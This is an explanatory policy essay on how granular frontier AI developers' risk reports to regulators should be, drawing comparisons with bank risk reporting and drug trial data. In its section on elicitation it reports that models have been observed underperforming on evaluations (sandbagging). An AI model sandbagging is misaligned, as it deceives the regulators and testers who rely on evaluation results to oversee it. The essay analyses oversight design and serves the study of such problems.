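# How detailed should the risk reports be that regulators require from frontier AI developers?

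## What a risk report can contain, from a verdict to raw records

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the best known, train models at or near the highest level of capability. In 2024 and 2025, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York passed laws that require these companies to report on the severe risks of their models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and found broad agreement that developers should assess such risks and publish how they manage them.

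Regulators agree less about detail. California and New York accept a summary of the developer's assessment, while the EU's Code of Practice calls for a Model Report that sets out the evidence for each risk. A report's granularity is how finely its author has to break it down. A report can range from one sentence declaring the model safe enough to every answer the model gave in testing.

Regulators have to ask developers for this information because they can find out little of it themselves. As *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains, developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did in internal tests, but much of that stays inside the company. Outsiders cannot build their own copy to study, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing the public product is of limited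 help because the leading companies also have internal models more capable than anything they sell. Companies' voluntary publications rarely give the precise conditions of a test or let readers see whether the company softened or withheld bad findings, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that an American executive order, since rescinded, required developers to provide "information, reports, or records" about their training of powerful models but did not specify what those records had to contain.

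### Evaluations, elicitation, thresholds and compute

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. In red-teaming, people look for ways to make the model misbehave. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only, for example, an internet search.

A score depends on both the model and how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this work, called elicitation, as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities" after training. The network is a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them. A model that fails a question without help may succeed with a search tool, more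 time to reason and five attempts. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak, that the testers made too little effort or that the model held back, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have observed models underperforming in evaluations, which is known as sandbagging.

"Threshold" can refer to a level of risk or to a test score. A risk threshold is the limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and crossing it triggers some action, such as stronger safeguards. Companies usually define theirs as a capability, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Someone then has to decide which test scores would indicate that capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), asks developers to state which scores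 would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

The other kind of threshold determines whom a law covers. It is usually set in terms of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single steps of arithmetic. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs poses "systemic risk". In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the European Commission's Code of Practice on severe risks, the drafting chairs wrote that they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind, and that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds of this sort "often imperfect but necessary tools".

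### Five levels of detail

A developer can report on the same model at five levels: one overall verdict; a conclusion for each threat; evaluation results for each threat; the methods, the elicitation and every run behind those results; and raw samples or direct access to the model. Take an invented developer with an invented Model M. Every figure about Model M below is made up. At the level of the verdict, the developer writes:

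> We have assessed Model M and conclude that, with its safeguards, it poses an acceptable level of catastrophic risk.

A regulator can check that the company made this claim, when it did so and who signed it. That is useful because the regulator can hold the company to the claim if it turns out to be false. But the sentence doesn't give an expert anything specific to dispute.

With a conclusion for each threat, the developer has to commit itself a little further:

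> The model is below our thresholds for biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. We set the biological weapons threshold at meaningful help to a novice in making a known pathogen. The model has reached our threshold for cyberattacks, and we have put additional safeguards in place.

Now a reader can check which risks the report covers. The list omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which all the American state bills in CSIS's comparison cover. A reader can also compare the wording of the biological threshold with the developer's frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer assesses and manages severe risks, and ask what the "additional safeguards" are. The reader still has to trust the developer that the biological conclusion is true.

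Evaluation results give the first itemised evidence:

> Model M scored 46% on a 100-question test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. Before testing, we decided to rule out the capability if the model scored below 50%. Practising virologists averaged 58%, and our previous model scored 31%.

The regulator can confirm that the developer followed its own rule, and can see how narrowly the model passed and how fast the scores are rising. If the 100 questions are a sample of those the developer might have asked, the regulator can also calculate the margin of error on the 46% score, which is about ten points either way (1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.10). A score four points below the line is therefore weak evidence that the model is below it.

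Comparison figures matter a good deal here. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at the scores that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six chemical and biological tests. Google had set them beside the scores of earlier Gemini models, so a reader could learn that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six the experts had sat a harder version, so the comparison flatters the model there.)

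The next level adds methods, elicitation and all runs:

> We ran the test ten times, and the model scored 41, 43, 44, 45, 46, 46, 47, 48, 49 and 51 (mean 46; 95% confidence interval across runs, 43.9 to 48.1). We tested the release version, with safety training active. It refused the same 14 questions in every run, and we marked refusals as wrong. The model had no search tool and one attempt per question.

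If refusals are excluded, Model M's score rises above the line, to 53% (46 of 86 questions). A refusal shows that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model knows the answer, and someone who found a way round the safeguard might get those answers too. A reader can also see that one run in ten scored above 50% even with refusals counted as failures, and that the testers tried less hard than a determined attacker would. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect of effort with a made-up model of their own. Its mean score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when the testers add scaffolding (software built around the model to help it with a task), allow it more resources and keep the best of five answers.

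Such choices affected the results OpenAI reported for its models o1 and o3. It tested both on a virology benchmark in a format with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the benchmark, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model has to pick out every correct option. Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had hidden a nine-point improvement. OpenAI may not have hidden it deliberately, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. Reed and colleagues examined three company reports from spring 2025, chosen for being among the most detailed available. None gave full details of elicitation, and none included a sample question.

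At the last level the developer stops choosing what to show:

> We attach all 1,000 graded responses, the questions and the answer key. The regulator's testers may query Model M directly, including a version without safety training.

The testers can now mark the answers again. Suppose a run had 46 answers marked right and 40 marked wrong, and the testers find that six of the 40 were right but used units missing from the answer key. McCaslin and colleagues warn about answer keys that are too strict in this way. The model's score then rises to 52 out of the 86 it answered, or 60%, about level with the virologists. Direct access lets the testers go beyond the developer's questions. If they give the version without safety training a search tool and it scores 67%, they have a result that isn't in any of the developer's files.

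How much outside evaluators can learn depends on their kind of access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access (sending prompts and reading outputs), grey-box access (some view of the model's internal workings, and the ability to train it further on chosen data) and white-box access (full view of the internals). They also note that transcripts may contain information about specific pathogens or weak points in the safeguards, which could do harm if leaked.

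The numbers for Model M all count against the developer, but more detail could also have helped it. For example, transcripts could have shown the model repeating memorised answers to questions in its training data, in which case 46% would overstate its ability. The number of levels can also vary from the five used here. Charnock and colleagues use three for internal evaluations, starting with bare assurances, such as OpenAI's statement to METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

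### What granularity leaves open

The level of detail a rule requires is easy to confuse with its other features, such as how often reports are due. A developer could file the one-sentence verdict every week, or the full transcripts once a year.

Regulators can also require more detail without requiring developers to make all of it public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted version of their findings and give the full text to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave hazardous details out of a public report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

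Reports can also have a fixed or free-form format. A fixed form can consist of a single box to tick, and a free-form report can run to hundreds of pages. A fixed format makes reports easier to compare. In the spring 2025 reports, all three companies gave results on versions of the same virology benchmark, but Reed and colleagues found that Google supplied confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic supplied human scores but no confidence intervals.

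A risk report on a planned release is a forecast, whereas an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. Incident reports have much shorter deadlines (72 hours under New York's law), and the EU's Code covers them under a separate commitment. The details a regulator needs about an incident, such as what happened and when, are little help in deciding how much test evidence to demand before a release.

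### Three tests for a reporting rule

Three tests make it possible to compare reporting rules, including rules from industries that have little in common with AI.

A report is informative to the extent that it changes what a careful regulator believes or does. That depends less on its length than on whether the developer of a dangerous model would have had to write something different. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is over the biological threshold. If developers would sign an "acceptable risk" verdict for 99% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones, the verdict lowers that chance only to about 9% (0.1 × 0.9, divided by 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99). A low score on a test is more informative. If 95% of safe models and only 20% of dangerous ones score low, a low score lowers the chance from 10% to about 2%.

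Gaming means making a report look better without making the model safer. A developer might pick the easier format of a test, put little effort into elicitation, or report only on the version with safeguards switched on. The first precedent McCaslin and colleagues mention is Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests. Outsiders can find it hard to tell gaming from haste or honest error, so it makes more sense to ask how easily a rule can be gamed than to guess at a company's motives.

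Burden is the staff time, money and delay that a reporting duty imposes on the developer and the regulator. It does not rise evenly with detail. A developer that has already run its tests can often describe a detail of its method in a few sentences, as McCaslin and colleagues found when they wrote sample answers for their own standard. Raw records take the developer almost no effort to compile, though both sides have to keep them secure, and most of the work falls on the reader. An expert who spent eight minutes re-marking each of Model M's answers to the 860 questions it did not refuse would need about 115 hours, nearly three working weeks, for one test of one threat.

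## Bank risk figures and loan-by-loan data

Bank supervisors have tried both approaches that AI regulators could now take. Since the 1990s they have let large banks measure their own risk and report summary figures. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve has also collected details of individual loans from the largest banks and estimated the losses itself. Economists have been able to check the reported figures against actual outcomes because banks make many loans and enough of them default each year.

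### Value-at-risk and default estimates

A bank must fund part of its business with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Capital is expensive to raise, so if supervisors require more of it from riskier banks and rely on the banks' own estimates of their risk, a bank saves money by reporting less risk.

For the trading book, meaning the securities and derivatives a bank buys and sells on the markets, the standard risk figure has been value-at-risk (VaR). It is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. If L is the loss over the period and α is the confidence level, then:

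> VaR(α) = the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α

When daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation. Suppose a bank has a $1 billion portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1%, or $10 million. Its one-day VaR is $23.3 million. VaR doesn't measure how much the bank would lose on the roughly one day in 100 when losses exceed that amount. Two portfolios can have the same VaR even if one would lose $25 million on its worst days and the other $500 million. This is one reason the Basel Committee, the international body where supervisors agree on common standards, later decided to replace VaR with a measure of the average loss on the worst days.

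Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, explain how the Committee's rules turned VaR into a capital requirement. A bank scaled its VaR up to ten days, typically by multiplying it by √10, and then multiplied the result by three. The invented bank would need $221 million in capital. Supervisors checked a bank's model by counting exceptions, the days when it lost more than its reported VaR. The multiplier stayed at three if there were no more than four exceptions in a year, then rose with further exceptions, reaching four at ten exceptions.

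If the bank estimates its volatility from a calm period and gets 0.7% instead of 1%, its VaR falls to $16.3 million and its capital requirement to $155 million. If the true volatility is still 1%, the bank can expect about 13 exceptions a year, enough for the highest multiplier, which is four. That raises its capital requirement to only $206 million, less than the $221 million it would have needed with an accurate estimate. Unless supervisors also make the bank repair its model, it can hold less capital by underestimating its volatility.

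The rules for loans were much cruder at first. Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, supervisors sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights, and a bank needed capital worth 8% of the weighted total. A $10 million company loan with a weight of 100% required $800,000 of capital, no matter how likely the company was to repay. Banks therefore had a reason to lend to the riskier borrowers within a group, who paid more interest.

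The second agreement, Basel II, let banks calculate the risk weights from their own estimates if a supervisor approved their models. The most important estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will default within a year. According to *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), lowering the PD of a typical large loan from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces its risk weight from about 90% to 75%. For a $10 million loan, that reduces the capital required at the 8% minimum by $120,000. A large bank may produce many thousands of these estimates, but each is still a conclusion, like an "acceptable risk" verdict on one loan.

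### The London Whale

In early 2012 traders in the London office of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, were building up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies default. One of the traders became known as the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the face value of the portfolio roughly tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In January the office's rising value at risk (VaR) pushed the whole bank over its own VaR limit for four days in a row.

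At the end of that month JPMorgan moved the office to a new VaR model. The office's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not cut their positions. JPMorgan's inquiry later found that staff had been copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million. It eventually lost about $6.2 billion on the trades.

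A regulator who saw only the VaR would have seen risk falling. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had little more information. According to the subcommittee, JPMorgan left figures for this portfolio out of its routine reports and answered the agency's questions with aggregate data. The subcommittee also blamed the agency for not asking why the VaR had halved after a limit breach it knew about. The bank's own managers had many other warnings, as the office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times between January and April.

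The spreadsheet error may have been unintentional. But the bank adopted the new model while it was over its limit, and its staff had much less reason to look for mistakes in a figure that brought the bank back under the limit than in one that put it further over.

### Checking the banks' figures

One scandal can't show whether banks in general report too little risk. Begley and colleagues studied the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, with 497 observations that each covered one bank in one quarter. An accurate 99% VaR model should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions in a quarter with about 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.54, so their models look slightly cautious over the whole period.

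The average is misleading because the banks had 0.09 exceptions per quarter before 2007 and 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007 to 2009. The increase could mean that markets became more volatile than anyone had foreseen. To separate bad luck from incentives, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself at other times and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should not exceed that VaR more often. The extra exceptions therefore suggest that banks reported VaRs that were too low for the risk they had taken.

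A bank in trouble might also just have a bad model. Begley and colleagues tested this at the line between four and five exceptions a year, where the penalties begin. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. This is persuasive if model quality doesn't change sharply between four exceptions and five, which Begley and colleagues have to assume. They also found that when banks were short of capital, their VaR responded less to recent market volatility, so banks may have lowered it through their choice of volatility figures.

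*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) makes a cleaner comparison, using the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had applied to use their own models under Basel II. These banks moved their loans over in batches as supervisors approved each model, and they reported probabilities of default both for loans they had moved and for those they had not. For a while, therefore, each bank's estimates determined its required capital for only some of its loans.

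The estimates for the waiting loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, but the estimates for loans where the PD affected capital were too low in every year. Those loans had a lower average PD than the waiting ones (1.8% against 2.6%), yet more of them defaulted. Behn and colleagues then looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan. A PD is supposed to describe the company alone, so the two banks should have agreed. Instead, the PD for the same company in the same year was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it affected capital. At the typical PD, this cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

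The banks seem to have known that the loans they had moved were riskier than their reported PDs implied. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on these loans and 7.9% on the others. Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the moved loans if the formula had used actual default rates.

This could happen without anyone falsifying a number. The PDs of existing loans did not drop when banks moved them to the new system, and the gap was widest for loans granted after the reform. Behn and colleagues think the reform changed how banks used their discretion, and they say explicitly that they are not alleging fraud. Supervisors approved each model only after the bank had used it for at least three years. But many banks had more than a hundred models, with thousands of parameters in total, and a supervisor checking one assumption at a time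 would have struggled to see that so many were biased in the same direction.

Plosser and Santos found the same tendency in the United States by comparing different banks' PDs for the same loan. They used data that American regulators collect on large syndicated loans, which several banks make together. Between 2010 and 2013, 15 banks reported PDs on 14,870 of these loans. Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's PD was from the middle estimate for that loan. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the middle estimate, and another's were 69% above it.

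Banks with less capital estimated lower probabilities of default (PDs) for their borrowers. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower gave PDs that were 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks was as much as one percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio on a typical portfolio by up to a third. The effect was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about whom outsiders know more. The low-capital banks' PDs also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. If those banks had merely been more optimistic, their PDs should have explained their interest rates as well as other banks' PDs did.

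This method can't show which bank was right. If every bank holding a loan understates the risk, the middle estimate is too low as well. The size of the problem is also uncertain. Research published by the Federal Reserve Board, also on syndicated loans, found that nine banks' PDs differed substantially, but only a few banks consistently reported higher or lower PDs than the others. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that lenders charge more for loans on which banks' PDs differ widely, even after allowing for measurable risk. This suggests that some of the disagreement is honest and reflects real uncertainty about the borrower.

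Even so, three research teams using different data and comparisons found that banks reported less risk when they had more to gain from it. The German evidence is the strongest because it includes data on loan defaults. Each team had to break the figures down to see the problem, by quarter in one study and by loan in the other two. A supervisor with only each bank's total capital ratio could not have seen it.

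### A limit on what banks can gain

The Basel Committee kept the banks' models but limited how much capital they could save. Under the output floor, which it agreed in 2017, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with standard weights that supervisors set. It then has to use:

> the larger of (the models' total) and (72.5% of the standard total)

If a bank's total is $100 billion under the standard method and $60 billion under the models, it must count $72.5 billion. At the 8% minimum, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion. The floor applies to the bank's overall total. Regulators are phasing it in over several years, and in the EU it reaches its full level in 2030.

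With the floor, supervisors don't have to work out which of a bank's thousand assumptions is too generous, because a bank whose total is already down to the floor gains nothing by understating it further. Above the floor, banks still have the same incentive to understate, and one whose honest total is $90 billion can still report $75 billion.

The German figures suggest that a bank could underreport risk by enough to matter without reaching the floor. The loans that banks had moved to their own models had an average risk weight of 49.0%, compared with 61.6% for the loans still under standard rules. If a whole bank had the same ratio, its models' total would be about 80% of the standard total, and the floor would have no effect. The comparison is rough because these were different loans and the Committee has since revised the standard weights.

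The floor may also require an honest bank with very safe loans to hold more capital than those loans warrant, which gives the bank some reason to replace them with riskier loans that pay more. Behn and colleagues still favour limits of this kind because they think supervisors have little chance of policing the models.

### The Federal Reserve's loan data

The Federal Reserve also avoids relying on banks' estimates in its annual stress test, which checks whether each large bank could keep lending through a severe recession. The Fed collects the data a bank would use to make an estimate and makes its own.

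Bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets report these facts on a set of forms called the FR Y-14, which they file monthly, quarterly and annually. The monthly form has a row for each mortgage and credit card account. The quarterly form lists the bank's larger corporate loans, with the borrower's financial data, the type and value of the collateral and dozens of other items. The annual form contains the bank's own stress test projections, and the Federal Reserve Board also requires a description of the methods behind them. The regulator therefore receives the bank's view of its risks along with the data it needs to reach a different view.

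The test starts with an imagined recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and so on. The Federal Reserve's models then estimate, for each type of loan, how likely borrowers are to default in that recession and how much the bank would lose when they did. In simplified form:

> expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

If a $10 million loan has a 6% chance of default in the recession and the bank would recover 60% of the debt, the expected loss is $240,000 (0.06 × 0.4 × $10 million). The Federal Reserve adds up the losses on loans and trading, subtracts them from projected income, and calculates how far the bank's capital ratio would fall. A bank whose ratio would fall further must hold a larger "stress capital buffer" on top of the minimum.

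A bank can't directly lower this requirement by adjusting its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. It would have to misreport facts, such as a building's value or whether a borrower has missed payments. That is riskier for the bank than choosing a favourable assumption, because an examiner can check the facts against the loan file. The bank can still change which loans it makes to suit what it knows of the Federal Reserve's models.

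The Federal Reserve Board's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, puts the burden of the FR Y-14 at 774,828 hours a year for 35 companies. That is about 22,000 hours each, or eleven people working full time, and it excludes the hours that Federal Reserve staff spend on the data. The total was higher in 2019, at 858,384 hours. Eleven salaries are a minor expense for a company with more than $100 billion in assets. The same duty would be a much larger burden for a small bank, but smaller banks are exempt.

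The May notice also shows unusually closely how officials decided which details were worth collecting. The Board had proposed to ask banks for more about their loans to private credit funds and other nonbank lenders. Several commenters asked it to match the categories that regulators had proposed for other bank reports. The Board insisted on a finer breakdown because those five categories were "not sufficiently granular for stress testing purposes". It also kept a new item on whether borrowers have broken the financial conditions in their loan contracts, since this often happens well before they miss a payment. It dropped repayment schedules for corporate loans after banks objected that these would be laborious to report and of little use. It also dropped a proposed extra filing of year-end data on trading partners, accepting that the figures would differ little from those it already received.

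In each case, officials weighed a specific item against a specific use. They could do this because they had models that needed data and knew which inputs were missing. They were still slow. The Board proposed the changes in June 2024, and most take effect at the end of December 2026. When it made the proposal, the Board had yet to answer 89 questions from banks about how to fill in the form.

### Opening the stress test to the public

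Banks have long complained that they could not see how the Federal Reserve's stress-test models calculated their losses, and in December 2024 industry groups sued for more say in the tests. PolicyRisk's *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests* (2025) summarizes the Board's late-2025 proposal to publish the models' equations, variables and coefficients every year. In February 2026 the Board froze the existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models, according to a statement in Mondo Visione's *Federal Reserve Board Finalizes Hypothetical Scenarios For Its Annual Stress Test* (2026).

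On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board voted 6 to 1 for the final changes to its stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, in the trade paper American Banker). The Board will invite comments on the scenarios and models each year and average each bank's results over two years. Its stated aims are transparency, public accountability and steadier capital requirements (Federal Reserve Board, 2026). The averaging starts in 2028, and the Board expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn).

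Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes in them, and a bank with a wrong capital requirement can fairly expect to know why. But it also lets every bank see which loans are riskier than the models estimate. A bank that holds many of those loans passes the test more easily without being any safer. Averaging delays changes in the capital requirement, so if a bank's risk doubles in a year, its requirement at first reflects only half of the increase.

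Michael Barr, the governor who voted against, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, told reporters that the Board should stop using the test to set capital because it was increasingly hollow. He would instead use stress tests to find weak points and challenge banks' assumptions. All the large banks passed in 2026 and then paid record sums to shareholders, as 鲍 also reported. The passes could mean that the banking system is strong or that the test is easy, and only a severe recession would show which.

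### Would a simpler measure do better?

*The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, is the best-known criticism of this way of regulating. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. They argued that regulators facing an uncertain world should likewise rely on a few simple rules. A complex model has many parameters, and estimating them all takes far more historical data than anyone has. With too little data, the model fits accidents of the past and then predicts badly.

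In a test of about 100 of the world's largest banks, using figures from the end of 2006, risk-weighted capital ratios did not reliably distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, even though these ratios were calculated using detailed models and risk weights. The leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets with no adjustment for risk, did distinguish them.

That result is serious because the rules are supposed to prevent bank failures, but later evidence from Germany suggests a different explanation for it. Models with too little data should err in both directions, whereas the German banks' PDs were too low where capital depended on them and roughly right elsewhere. The approved models were also better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. So the models contained useful information about risk, but the banks'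 incentives biased the estimates that determined capital. A regulator who discarded the models would remove that bias but also lose the information.

Banks can game a leverage ratio too. At the end of 2006 most of the world's large banks faced no leverage requirement, so they had less reason to manage the ratio than they would under such a rule, but some still had reasons to do so. The court-appointed examiner in the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy found that the bank had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet for the end of a quarter in 2008 to make its leverage look lower to investors. A pure leverage rule also has the same defect as the 1988 agreement, because a bank needs the same capital for a risky loan as for a safe one and earns more on the risky one.

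Haldane and Madouros make a strong case against letting a bank's capital depend entirely on complicated calculations that the bank controls. Their argument is weaker against collecting detailed data. A regulator can set requirements with a simple rule, such as a leverage ratio or an output floor, and still use loan records to check whether the rule is working. Behn and colleagues, for example, relied on a loan register to make their own case for simpler rules.

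### From loans to AI models

Supervisors can catch a bank that underestimates defaults because defaults are common. If a bank with 10,000 similar loans reports a default probability of 0.4% for the year when the true figure is 0.8%, it has predicted 40 defaults and will have about 80, far too many to blame on chance. Suppose a frontier AI developer reports that its models have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the true chance is 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% if the developer is right and about 90% if it is wrong. A regulator that saw no catastrophe in ten years would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the developer's estimate was accurate.

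An AI regulator therefore can't check forecasts of catastrophe against outcomes, but it could check forecasts of more ordinary events. A developer might have to predict how a new model will perform in an outside tester's evaluation, or how many attempts an expert red-teamer will need to get past its safeguards. Results would come in within weeks, and the regulator could identify a developer whose forecasts were always too reassuring, just as bank regulators identify a bank with too many exceptions. This would test the developer's candour and skill, but bank data can't show whether a developer that forecasts test results well also has good judgement about catastrophe.

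Regulators could also compare separate assessments of the same risk, as they could with syndicated loans, where several banks assessed the same borrower. Only one company normally reports on an AI model, so a regulator would have to get a second opinion by giving outside testers access. In Germany, the interest rates banks charged reflected a risk that their estimates of default probability left out. The nearest equivalent in an AI company may be how it acts when it isn't reporting to the regulator, such as how tightly it restricts its own staff's use of a new model.

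The stress test is much harder to copy. The Federal Reserve can turn a row on the FR Y-14 into an expected loss because it has decades of records on how borrowers with given incomes, debts and collateral behaved in past recessions. Nobody has a comparable formula for turning 1,000 graded answers about virology into a probability that someone will build a weapon. With the answers, a regulator can check the developer's score, as the testers did with Model M, and might find that it should have been 60% instead of 46%. Experts would still have to judge what a score of 60% means for public safety.

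The same gap affects the output floor. Supervisors could set standard weights for loans because they knew roughly how much ordinary loans lose. An AI regulator could require every developer to run one standard test with a fixed amount of elicitation, and reject any conclusion much more favourable than the result. This would give developers less room to choose an easy format, but officials would have to keep replacing the test as models learned to pass it or developers trained on its questions. Regulators may be too slow to do this, since the Federal Reserve took two and a half years to add a few items to a form about loans.

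## Patient-level trial data and single-event safety notices for drugs

Bank supervisors can wait for borrowers to default and compare the results with the forecasts, but drug regulators have to decide earlier. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States or the EU until a regulator approves it. By then perhaps a few thousand people have taken it, nearly all of them in trials that the company designed, paid for and analysed. A regulator reading a risk report on an unreleased AI model is in much the same position.

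Drug regulators also have long experience receiving datasets that cover every patient in a trial and notices about single patients who fell ill.

### What a drug maker files

An application for drug approval opens with summaries by the company's experts of what the trials found. It also includes a clinical study report for each trial, often thousands of pages long. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, a study report contains the trial's full protocol (the plan its staff had to follow), the statistical analysis plan, the results for every outcome, and tables of individual patients' data. But the tables may be only printed pages, which nobody can load into a statistics program.

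The company can also hand over the datasets themselves. EMA (2022), the European Medicines Agency, defines this "raw data" as individual patient data in a structured electronic format, ready for someone else to analyse again. Most companies follow the standards of an industry body called CDISC. One set of files holds the data roughly as the trial's staff collected them, and another holds the variables that the company's statisticians prepared for analysis. Here is a much simplified version with four invented patients from a trial of an antidepressant, in which a lower score means milder depression:

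| Patient | Treatment | Score at start | Score at week 4 | Score at week 8 | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Drug | 24 | 15 | 8 | |
| 102 | Drug | 26 | 25 | missing | Nausea |
| 103 | Placebo | 25 | 18 | 13 | |
| 104 | Placebo | 23 | 17 | 15 | |

If the company averages only the patients who finished, the drug group improved by 16 points and the placebo group by 10. Patient 102, in the drug group, dropped out after improving by one point. If an analyst carries that patient's last score forward to week 8, the drug group's average improvement falls to 8.5 points, below the placebo group's. Neither method is always right, and four patients are too few to prove anything. But a regulator who has the patient-level rows can try both methods in a few minutes, while one who reads only that "patients on the drug improved by six points more" cannot tell that the result depends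 on how the company treated the dropouts.

### American and European practice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks drug companies for patient-level trial data, and its statisticians rerun the companies' main analyses and try others. For trials that began after December 2016, companies must supply the data in a standard electronic format.

European regulators have mostly worked from the company's own analysis. EMA's committee on human medicines gives each application to assessors from the national agencies. *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* described the filings these assessors received around 2012 as mainly text, with aggregate results from the applicant's statistics. Thomas Lang, a contributor to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*, wrote that the assessors worked without electronic patient-level data. They had the legal power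 to ask for it. On its page *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, EMA still says that companies file clinical summaries or patient listings in PDF, and that this can slow the evaluation.

It is hard to tell how much the FDA's practice of reanalysing patient-level data improves decisions. *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2020) looked at 107 applications and found that the two agencies eventually reached the same decision on 98% of them. If reanalysis often overturned companies' conclusions, the FDA should have refused many drugs that EMA accepted. But companies usually submit the same trials to both agencies. A company that expects the FDA to rerun its figures has good reason to get them right in its European filing too, so EMA may have benefited from checks it did not carry out. The comparison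 can't show what European filings would look like if no regulator had the data.

### The European pilot

In 2022 EMA and the national agencies began a pilot in which companies could volunteer to send patient-level datasets with their applications. EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) lists them as a new neurological drug, a new gastroenterological drug, a near-copy of an existing biological medicine in endocrinology, and changes to the approvals of a cancer drug and a skin drug.

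EMA surveyed the participants. Of those who answered, 83% thought the data had added value to the assessment, for example by revealing things the summaries did not show or by letting assessors answer their own questions instead of sending them to the company. The share who thought the data had added value in choosing which trial sites to inspect was 93%.

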